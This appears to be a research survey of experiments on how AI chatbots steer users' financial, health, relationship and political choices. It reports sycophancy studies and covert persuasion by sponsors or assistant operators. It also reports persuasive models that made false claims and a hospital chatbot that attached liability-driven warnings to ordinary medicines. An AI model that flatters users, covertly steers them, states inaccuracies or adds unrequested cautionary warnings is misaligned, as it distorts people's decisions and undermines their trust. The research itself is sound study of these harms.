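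Competence did not offer much protection either. Among people who invested at least 67 units, 88% chose the better fund without help, but only 48% chose it when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Those who invested less gained the most from good advice. Only 28% of them chose correctly on their own, perhaps because the fund with the lower percentage fee looked cheaper. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, between 74% and 86% chose it.

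These shifts were large, but the fees and expected returns imply that choosing the worse fund cost an investor at most 9 pence on average, compared with average earnings of £4.46 for the whole study. Participants could not easily see how small the difference was, but few people would check a chatbot's reasoning as carefully with a few pounds at stake as they would with a pension.

With real savings, the effect of a small difference in fees grows for as long as the money stays invested. An extra charge of 0.5% a year reduces the final value of a sum invested for 30 years by about 14%. Changes in opinion fade after a conversation, and someone who overpays by $3 for a vacuum cleaner does so only once, but a badly chosen fund charges its fee every year with no further steering. Steering that changed few decisions could therefore do a lot of harm if those decisions were about long-term savings.

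### A lifetime of financial advice

Small differences in the saving advice that users receive can add up over decades, even when no seller is behind the advice. To estimate this effect, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts describing their finances to an AI model and requesting advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until death or age 89. For each year of a simulated person's life, they gave GPT-5.2 a prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the simulated person's figures filled in. The simulated person followed the advice, and a model of jobs, wages and markets determined the outcome.

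Most people would have been better off following the advice. In every age group, more than 20% of the respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, and a third of all respondents owned no stocks. Virtually all the simulated people following the advice had passed $10,000 by age 30, and nearly all came to own stocks, mostly through diversified funds. Among its faults, the advice led simulated people who lost their jobs to cut their spending roughly in half, even if they had ample savings. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave broadly similar advice.

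The researchers also ran the simulation with prompts from one group of respondents at a time, keeping wages, job losses and market returns the same. The table shows how much less wealth people had at age 60 when the prompts came from the first group in each pair.

| Groups compared | Difference in wealth at 60 |
|---|---|
| Women and men | $60,000 (4.1%) |
| People with lower and higher financial literacy | $46,000 (4.1%) |
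| People who had not used AI for financial advice and people who had | $100,000 (5.7%) |

The gap between women and men came mainly from a difference of 2.94 percentage points in the average share of wealth that the advice put into stocks. By a rough calculation, if stocks return 6 points a year more than safe assets, holding 2.94 points less in stocks lowers the yearly return by about 0.18 points and the value of an investment after 20 years by about 3.5%. The average share in stocks can't fully explain the gaps between groups, though, because the two literacy groups differed by only 1.64 points and still ended up 4.1% apart.

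Some of this difference came from the model and some from the users. Men's prompts were more likely to mention stocks and investment strategies, while women's were more likely to mention debt. To separate the two causes, Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. With the same prompt, the female label lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.54 points. The recommended share was also 0.96 points lower for prompts written by women than for those written by men, whichever label was added. So about a third of the combined difference came from the model. In the MIT article *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey applies this one-third to the gap in wealth, but the researchers measured it for a single year's advice and warn against comparing it with the lifetime figures.

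The 0.54-point difference is a clear case of low-salience steering that probably nobody intended. No user could detect it, because the recommended share in stocks typically varied by 6.5 points, about 12 times as much, when the researchers put the same question to the model five times. A tester would need more than 2,000 answers for each label to find the difference reliably. Over a lifetime of advice, however, the tilt would remain after most of the random variation had averaged out.

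It is less clear whether this tilt does harm. Holding fewer stocks lowers average wealth but also reduces risk. Choukhmane told Vereckey that the model might be making reasonable inferences about how women's circumstances differ, or might have learned a bias from its training data. Even if it is a bias, a woman who follows the advice could still end up considerably richer than if she had never asked, though worse off than a man who asks the same question. A fair assessment has to count both effects, because the advice could do good overall and still contain a correctable error.

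All these figures assume that people follow the advice every year of their lives. Choi and colleagues found that only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase in their savings contributions, even though accepting required no action. If people ignore much of an assistant's advice about saving, both the benefits and the gaps will be smaller than in the simulation.

GPT-5.2 often named specific products that users had not asked about. Vanguard's funds appeared in 7% of its answers, while fewer than 3% of respondents named any particular fund. In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, Blumberg (2026) reports that de Silva considers such recommendations reasonable but thinks developers may have an incentive to get people to buy certain products. If a commercial motive led an assistant to recommend a similar fund that charged 0.5% a year more, the cost over a working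 life would probably exceed any of the gaps in the table.

### After the first purchase

None of these experiments followed a real buyer to a second purchase. Repeated use could make steering stronger if an assistant earns trust with good advice about small things, or weaker if users come to suspect it. People valued their books less after the debriefing, which suggests that learning about the steering can make customers less satisfied. A company that wants to keep its customers may therefore prefer concealed persuasion, even though it persuades fewer of them. Testing the effect of repeated use would require a trial in which people spend their own money with the same assistant for months.

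People who spend their own money have a reason to check a recommendation. The e-book readers paid nothing, and the shoppers in the studies by Werner and colleagues and Sabour and colleagues had imaginary budgets. An assistant would probably be less successful at persuading real buyers to choose a $300 vacuum cleaner over an equally good one for $150. However, the sponsored books were selected at random, and a real advertiser might persuade more effectively by paying to reach only the people most likely to want its product.

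The experiments also left out competition, since each assistant promoted one option and nobody argued for the others. In a real market, rival manufacturers can pay for the same place in an answer, and rival assistants can recommend different brands. This competition would even out the brands' sales, but it protects buyers only if they compare assistants or switch to a better one.

People can learn to discount bad advice only if they find out that it was bad. Someone who buys a vacuum cleaner that leaves dog hair on the carpet knows within a week, and she can return it and trust the assistant less next time. An investor in the worse of two index funds sees her savings rise and fall with the market but never sees what the other fund would have paid. People should therefore correct for biased advice about household goods much sooner than for biased advice about investments, where a single decision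 can also lose them far more money.

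## Experiments on AI advice about health and relationships

People learn little from experience about which personal advice to discount. Someone who sleeps better after starting a supplement can't be sure that the supplement helped, and someone who never rings her sister won't find out how the call would have gone. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) measured how often people act on such advice. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population.

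### How many people follow the advice

Most participants chose health, careers or relationships and discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and reported what they had done. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

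The gap of 16 percentage points is more informative than the 75.6%. Most people who talked with the model about hobbies also said they had followed its advice. Some of them probably wanted to please the researchers, or counted anything vaguely similar as following the advice. Comparing the groups removes whatever over-reporting they have in common.

Even the gap does not show how many decisions the advice changed, because every group received some advice and the trial can't show what people with the same problems would have done without any. Someone the model advised to go to bed earlier may already have been planning to. Nobody checked participants' reports either, and people may exaggerate more about a serious problem than about a hobby. Studies in this field often don't verify what people did. According to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for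 health purposes*, research on symptom-checking chatbots has mostly measured whether people intend to follow the advice.

For half of the people who discussed a problem, the chatbot had their personal details and their answers to questions about the problem. This raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. The true effect could be from almost nothing to 8 points, but 4 points is about three times the average effect in the American nudge units' trials. An assistant with access to months of conversations has far more information about its user than this chatbot had, so the effect of personalization could be larger. Instructing the chatbot to give more specific advice, or to be more careful about safety, made no clear difference.

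Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that people follow advice most readily when little depends on it, although the claim about everyday steering often implies this. They used a model to grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice in each conversation was, and these grades did not reliably predict whether people followed it. More than 60% of people who received high-stakes advice said they had acted on it. People followed advice most often for problems of intermediate severity and least often for the most severe problems, where 62% still followed it.

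These are correlations, and most participants brought fairly minor problems. Still, they are evidence against assuming that everyday steering only affects small choices, such as which vacuum cleaner to buy. Steering that affects whether someone leaves a job or a partner could cost far more than $3 per changed decision.

The researchers detected no benefit from following the advice. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, perhaps because hobbies are a more cheerful subject. Two to three weeks later, the groups did not differ. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who had not, but this was also true in the hobby group. Those who followed the advice may have been more motivated to change something in their lives to begin with.

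### Taking the user's side

The model in the British trial had no instructions to push people in any particular direction. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the tendency of many assistants to agree with users. They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

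This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because it matches the average result for three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47). If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in ordinary requests for advice, compared with 39% for people. These rates leave out answers that took no clear position, and the typical model took a side in only 885 of 3,027 requests.

Another set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked 2,000 posts whose writers were in the wrong, according to the forum's readers. The models' answers supported the writer in 51% of cases.

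Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much ratings on seven-point scales differed between people who received sycophantic replies and those who received replies disapproving of what they had done.

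| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, though a one-point shift on a seven-point scale is still large for one short chat. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. In these messages, half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

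Presenting the reply as AI-written made people trust it less but did not reduce its influence. The labels in the e-book experiment had a similarly weak effect.

None of the experiments had a neutral group. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so they compared agreement with disapproval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving replies, which could have made people doubt themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral AI. In an additional study of 1,099 people, they found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so both results can be correct. But they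 suggest that an assistant that merely agrees does less harm than the table implies.

It is also unclear how much being less apologetic harms users. The imagined conflicts came from posts by people whom strangers had judged to be at fault. In the live chats, nobody knew who was at fault, and a woman whose sister bullies her may be better off not apologising.

### Tilts that nobody pays for

Training on users' preferences can produce this tilt without a sponsor, and Cheng and colleagues found that users prefer agreement. Participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. A developer who tracks satisfaction and return visits would therefore count increased agreement as an improvement. The experiments measured only users' preferences, so the effect on training is an inference, but it would explain why models from rival companies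 share the tendency.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that users prefer agreement when they can compare assistants. They had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Nearly half chose one of the others, so there is demand for less agreeable assistants. But when a tilt comes from users' own preferences, every company's model will tend to share it, so switching assistants gives users little protection.

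Legal caution may also tilt advice. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 experiment that gave randomly chosen patients at a large public hospital in China access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. But when it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without a warning 95% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned medicines in 11% of their messages, and the chatbot mentioned them in 59% of its replies.

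Patients' and doctors' decisions then shifted in the same direction. Across 11,666 visits, access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from nearly 90%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from a little over 20%. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access. If access made a difference only when patients used the chatbot, using it lowered prescriptions by about 27 points and raised testing by 16.

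This evidence is stronger than any survey's because it comes from the medical records of people with real complaints. Simply offering the chatbot had more than three times the average effect of the American nudge units' trials. A doctor also had to agree to each change, and the effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' own research.

Chen and colleagues attribute the tilt to developers' fear of being sued. If a drug harms someone, the company whose chatbot recommended it could face a lawsuit, while patients and hospitals bear the cost of an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published guidelines include protecting the company from legal harm among their aims. The researchers also gave the patients' opening messages to six other models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. All six recommended tests without warnings far more often than they did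 medicines, though the rate for medicines ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues argue that a neutral reading of the medical evidence would not vary so much between companies.

The variation suggests that design choices affect how cautious a model is, but it doesn't show that fear of lawsuits is the reason. A chatbot that can't examine anyone has good medical grounds for suggesting a test. The experiment also compared patients who had a chatbot with patients who had none, so it can't separate the effect of the tilt from the effect of being better informed. Some patients may have asked for fewer medicines because they understood their illness better.

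It is also unclear whether the patients were worse off. Overuse of antibiotics is a well-known problem in China, so the chatbot may have been counteracting an existing bias. Total spending did not change significantly, and patients with access to the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. But some may have gone without a medicine they needed. In a survey that only 13% of patients answered, 84.5% of those with access intended to follow their doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others.

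### Days, weeks and months of advice

The hospital's records also show that, three to six months after the experiment, visits by patients who had had access were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. That is about 60% of the original effect, though the result is only marginally significant. The effect on prescriptions had disappeared, so the same conversation can evidently influence one decision for longer than another.

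Most people who use an assistant for advice consult it more than once. In *Tailored to you*, another Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, one received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and one received no information about the user.

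Over the five days, people felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and more useful, with each rating rising by about 0.15 points per session. They also became more willing to take its advice, by 0.08 points per session. These changes were similar with all three versions, and they fit the earlier suggestion that d in the persistence formula may grow as trust develops.

Personalisation had less consistent effects. After the first session, people using either personalised version were less ready to take advice than those using the version with no information about them, whereas in the British trial personalisation had increased advice-following. Knowledge of the user can't fully explain the early reluctance, because the version with a memory had no stored information yet. The wording of that version's instructions may have put people off. Readiness to take advice then rose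 in all three groups, and fastest among people whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile.

The evidence on repetition is weaker than that on personalisation, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot but not the number of sessions. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so there is no comparison with people who spent the week without one. Some of the increase could come from participants getting used to the daily survey. The analysis also excluded the roughly 10% of participants who dropped out, and they may have liked the conversations least.

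By the end of the week, people who had used the non-personalised chatbot or the one with a memory felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile remained as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. The researchers suggest that a chatbot with such a profile feels more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend, but they did not test this.

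Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer. In their largest study, 1,364 American adults either had no chatbot or had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

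A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the everyday effect may be even smaller, because the researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. However, the chatbot didn't remember earlier conversations, and a chatbot with memory might have had more influence.

The results are mixed on whether such effects build up. People with the sycophantic chatbot leaned more towards AI and less towards friends and family for advice, but this difference appeared early and persisted without clear growth, so it seems to have levelled off. Their feeling of being understood by the chatbot kept growing, and three weeks is too short to show where it would stop.

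Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for larger effects among people with weak social ties and found no evidence of them. This counts against the idea that the harm falls mostly on isolated people, though a general sample of this size would include too few people in crisis to rule out severe harm to a small number of users.

### Mistakes and benefits

An assistant can also do harm just by being wrong or unclear. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care was needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants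 using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group, and chose the right kind of care no more often than the control group.

Much of the chatbots' knowledge did not reach users. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers examined, the user's first message left out important information. The chatbots mentioned about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were not good at picking the right one. In one extreme case, two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

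The participants had no symptoms of their own, and the study ran in 2024 with older models. Newer models may ask better questions, but a more recent product also made serious errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool after its launch in January 2026, using 60 written cases and no human participants. The tool recognised typical strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. For instance, it recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours for a life-threatening complication of diabetes. In borderline cases, it was also much more likely to change its recommendation, usually towards less urgent care, when the description said that family or friends had played down the symptoms.

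Errors like these can outweigh a slight tilt. Suppose that one health question in 10,000 describes an emergency and that an assistant underestimates 52% of these emergencies. It would then give dangerously relaxed advice about once in every 19,000 questions. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a tilt delayed one treatment for every 500,000 questions. The errors would do as much harm as the tilt if only 4% of the people who received the relaxed advice delayed treatment because of it.

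An assistant that regularly underestimates emergencies biases its users' decisions in one direction, even if no one profits. This differs from commercial steering mainly in the developer's incentive to fix it. Developers have a strong incentive to correct a medical error, but much less to correct a bias that users like or that protects the company from lawsuits.

In the British advice trial, a separate model checked every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that seemed harmful. The researchers later judged that 0.09% of the replies had been potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one such reply in a single 20-minute conversation. At that rate, if 100 million people each had one conversation, roughly a million would see a potentially harmful reply. The trial found that well-being did not suffer, but it tested an assistant with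 more protection than usual.

Any estimate of the total harm from assistants has to allow for the ways they can help people. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of instructing a chatbot to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some of the 802 American participants used a chatbot that guided them step by step from describing their symptoms to choosing questions for the doctor. The others used the same model with minimal instructions. Afterwards, 73.8% of the people guided step by step felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the others, and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1%.

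The study came from Google, which makes the model. It did not establish whether either group received better treatment, and participants completed the survey after only about half of the conversations. Doctors who reviewed a sample without knowing the study's design also rated the structured version as more thorough. But their ratings of individual conversations did not significantly match the users' own, so feeling well prepared is not a reliable sign of good preparation.

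The 17-point improvement came entirely from instructions that users could not see. A company could change those instructions to promote a particular clinic or drug, and users who felt just as well prepared would have little reason to suspect it.

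## Experiments on AI and political opinion

Before AI chatbots became common, researchers had often tested whether election campaigns persuade voters, and they usually found little effect. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact with voters before American general elections and described the persuasive effects as minimal. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) cites that work for its estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than 1 percentage point. A 2020 analysis of 59 experiments on political advertisements, cited by Velez and colleagues, also found small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience.

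Voters can throw away a leaflet or ignore an advertisement, but most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to read and reply. They therefore measure only the effect of conversations that do take place. Comparing their results with those of real campaigns makes AI look more persuasive than it would be in an election.

### Conversations about policy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, conducted between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with an AI model and then rated the statement again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and told each model which side to argue for. Participants could stop after two turns without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns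 and nine minutes.

Compared with a control group, the conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side on a scale of agreement, and those who had disagreed at the start an average of 15.2 points. A 9.4-point shift does not mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to it. Conversation moved opinions more than the message did, by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from getting people to read an argument attentively, which campaigns find hard to do. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring made messages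 clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but the study was smaller and could easily have missed a difference of 3 points.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the simple instruction, as was deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing personal stories. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

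Extra training could also make a small model a strong persuader. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several replies would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose replies for a model small enough to run on a laptop. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. A group that wanted to persuade people would therefore not need a large AI company's cooperation, though it would still need to find an audience.

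More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, judged 81% of claims to be accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were judged accurate when it was told to provide facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

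Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most effective model, training and instructions could shift opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate.

Whether AI persuades better than people do is less settled. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) did not find enough evidence to conclude that there is an overall difference, and its results varied a lot between settings. The more recent *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that frontier models were more persuasive than experts who had prepared and had incentives to win. But according to the same paper, exposure varies far more than persuasiveness, so the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

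### Conversations about candidates

Voters often have firmer views about presidential candidates than about individual policies. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hause Lin and co-authors tested AI persuasion about candidates in three countries. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

The American experiment took place two months before the 2024 election and had 2,306 participants. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, though Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* puts the shift at 2.3. The shift towards Harris was about four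 times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, where the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The experiments involved 1,530 Canadians in the week before the 2025 federal election and 2,118 Poles in the two weeks before the presidential election. Facts mattered here too, as the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland when the researchers stopped the models from citing facts and data. In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents.

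Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift in opinion came from a 500-person experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. Both results suggest that persuasion works best on people who have not made up their minds, which may also be why Americans' views of Trump and Harris hardly changed. If so, a user with no settled opinion about vacuum cleaners should be easier to influence than a voter choosing a president.

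A change in preference affects an election only if it changes votes. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* paper and the one by Hackenburg and colleagues, said that about one in 10 participants in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States reported a different voting intention after the conversation, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Participants stated these intentions minutes after hearing one side, whereas voters in an election also hear from the other side. In the British petition experiments, the arguments that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures.

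### How much of the shift lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% of the effect remained from one set of conversations with GPT-4o and 42% from another. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained after a month in the American experiment on candidates.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found a somewhat more lasting effect. They assigned 5,198 Americans to a chatbot, a three-minute video or an unrelated video. The chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. In the three-minute video, a teacher made the same case by describing students he had taught. On a five-point scale that combined three questions about immigrants, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.363 points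 at first and by 0.206 after five weeks, so 57% of the effect remained. The teacher's video moved them almost as much, by 0.349 and 0.196 points.

On the question about college fees alone, support rose by about 13 percentage points at first but was only about 5 points higher after five weeks, so the share of the effect that persisted was closer to 40%. Estimates of how long persuasion lasts appear to depend on the question and on how researchers count the answers.

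If 40% of the effect survives each month, the persistence formula implies that monthly conversations would build up to at most 1.67 times the effect of one, so an initial shift of 9.4 points would level off at about 16 points. This assumes that the effect keeps fading at the same rate, which a single follow-up cannot establish. People may have absorbed what survives the first month into their views, in which case the effects of repeated conversations would build up further.

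Most of the effect of a September conversation about a candidate has probably faded by polling day in November. A campaign can wait until late October instead, but it then has only a few weeks to reach everyone it needs.

### What an audience costs

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Their second experiment, with 5,267 people and three political issues, compared a chatbot with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. They again found no consistent advantage for the chatbot. They then estimated the cost of persuading a voter by each method once a campaign has paid for the audience.

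The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance of persuading that person. For advertising, the calculation uses a price of $50 per 1,000 views, or $0.05 per view. It starts from the lasting effect of 5 percentage points in the first experiment and assumes that a real-life advertisement would have only 1% of that effect, or 0.05 percentage points. This gives a cost of $0.05/0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter.

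To find people to talk to the chatbot, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms, bought others that offered $1 for a conversation, and calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
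| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement and $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot's advantage depends on the 1% assumption. Chen and colleagues took that figure from a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals, whose estimates ranged from 1% to 60% with a median of 14%. At the median, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. They also assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment. Applying the 14% to the chatbot too would raise its cost to between about $340 and $530. That may be too harsh, since someone who chooses to chat is paying attention, but people who came through Meta engaged less than people on Prolific. The researchers deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to advertising, so their figures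 are better read as an upper limit on the chatbot's advantage than as a forecast. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed an opinion on immigration, and may not vote differently.

Finding enough people to talk to the chatbot is also difficult. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, who would yield about 5,500 persuaded voters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered payment, and 73 of them (0.9%) said at least two things to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would lead to about 57,000 being persuaded. Under the same assumptions, showing them a video advertisement instead would persuade 65,000, even though the chatbot has 100 times the effect on each person it talks to.

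### Politics inside an ordinary assistant

A company that runs a popular assistant doesn't have to pay to reach an audience. The experiment by Velez and colleagues, which ran from August to October 2026, tested whether such a company could use its audience for hidden persuasion. The participants, registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, first spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' chatbot. The final survey closed about a month before the midterm elections and measured opinions on basic income, so the study provides no direct evidence about how people voted.

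The researchers struggled to deliver the message even to people enrolled in their study. They had chosen basic income because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money, but after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the people assigned to hidden persuasion. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the chatbot's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken another 11 weeks.

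Low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Velez and colleagues estimate that the views of people who received the arguments shifted by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the 0.36 shift from one open conversation. The hidden arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The experiment is also a rare test of whether small political influences build up. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over the eight weeks. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. This is only weak evidence against accumulation, because even the top third had fewer than two such conversations each, too few to show what the effect of 50 would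 be.

The researchers ran a smaller experiment on the same platform in the third week, before the main treatment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to be either positive or balanced. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income, and 60% of the shift remained three weeks later. The difference suggests that an assistant can influence opinions without announcing a side if the user is already talking about the subject, as is nearly always the case in everyday advice.

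Wider use of chatbots could relax the limit on exposure in two ways. First, people who use an assistant more will raise politics with it more often, even if politics remains a tiny share of what they discuss. Only 0.74% of the 202,521 conversations on the platform during the treatment concerned the midterms, but that was still 1,501 conversations, or about one for every two participants over eight weeks. However, participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and a few enthusiasts may account for many of the 1,501.

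The second is that a company can apply a weak influence to all its users at once. Suppose a campaign advertises an openly persuasive chatbot to 100 million people. If 0.9% of them talk to it and it changes the answers of 21% of those, as the open conversation did in the study by Velez and colleagues, it changes about 190,000 answers. Now suppose an assistant with 100 million users has a hidden instruction that shifts answers by 1 percentage point, the researchers' estimate for their own hidden treatment. That changes a million answers. The true effect of the hidden treatment could be anywhere from zero to 3.7 points, and the participants were paid, so they may have used the chatbot more than they otherwise would have. Still, hidden persuasion could have a larger total effect than open persuasion even if it is 20 times weaker per person.

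This power belongs mainly to the few companies that run the assistants, and using it would carry a commercial risk. On five-point scales, people in the hidden group agreed 0.13 points more that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and 0.14 points less that they would keep using it, but they didn't use it less during the experiment. Velez and colleagues argue that pushing harder would make the persuasion easier to detect for users and for outsiders who compare the assistant's answers over time.

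### Suggestions that finish a sentence

Autocomplete has a ready opening to influence opinion because it responds to whatever the user is writing about. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and co-authors (*Science Advances*, March 2026), reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

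In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote without help. Others saw AI suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests, which they could accept by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. People who saw the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the effect of the suggestions.

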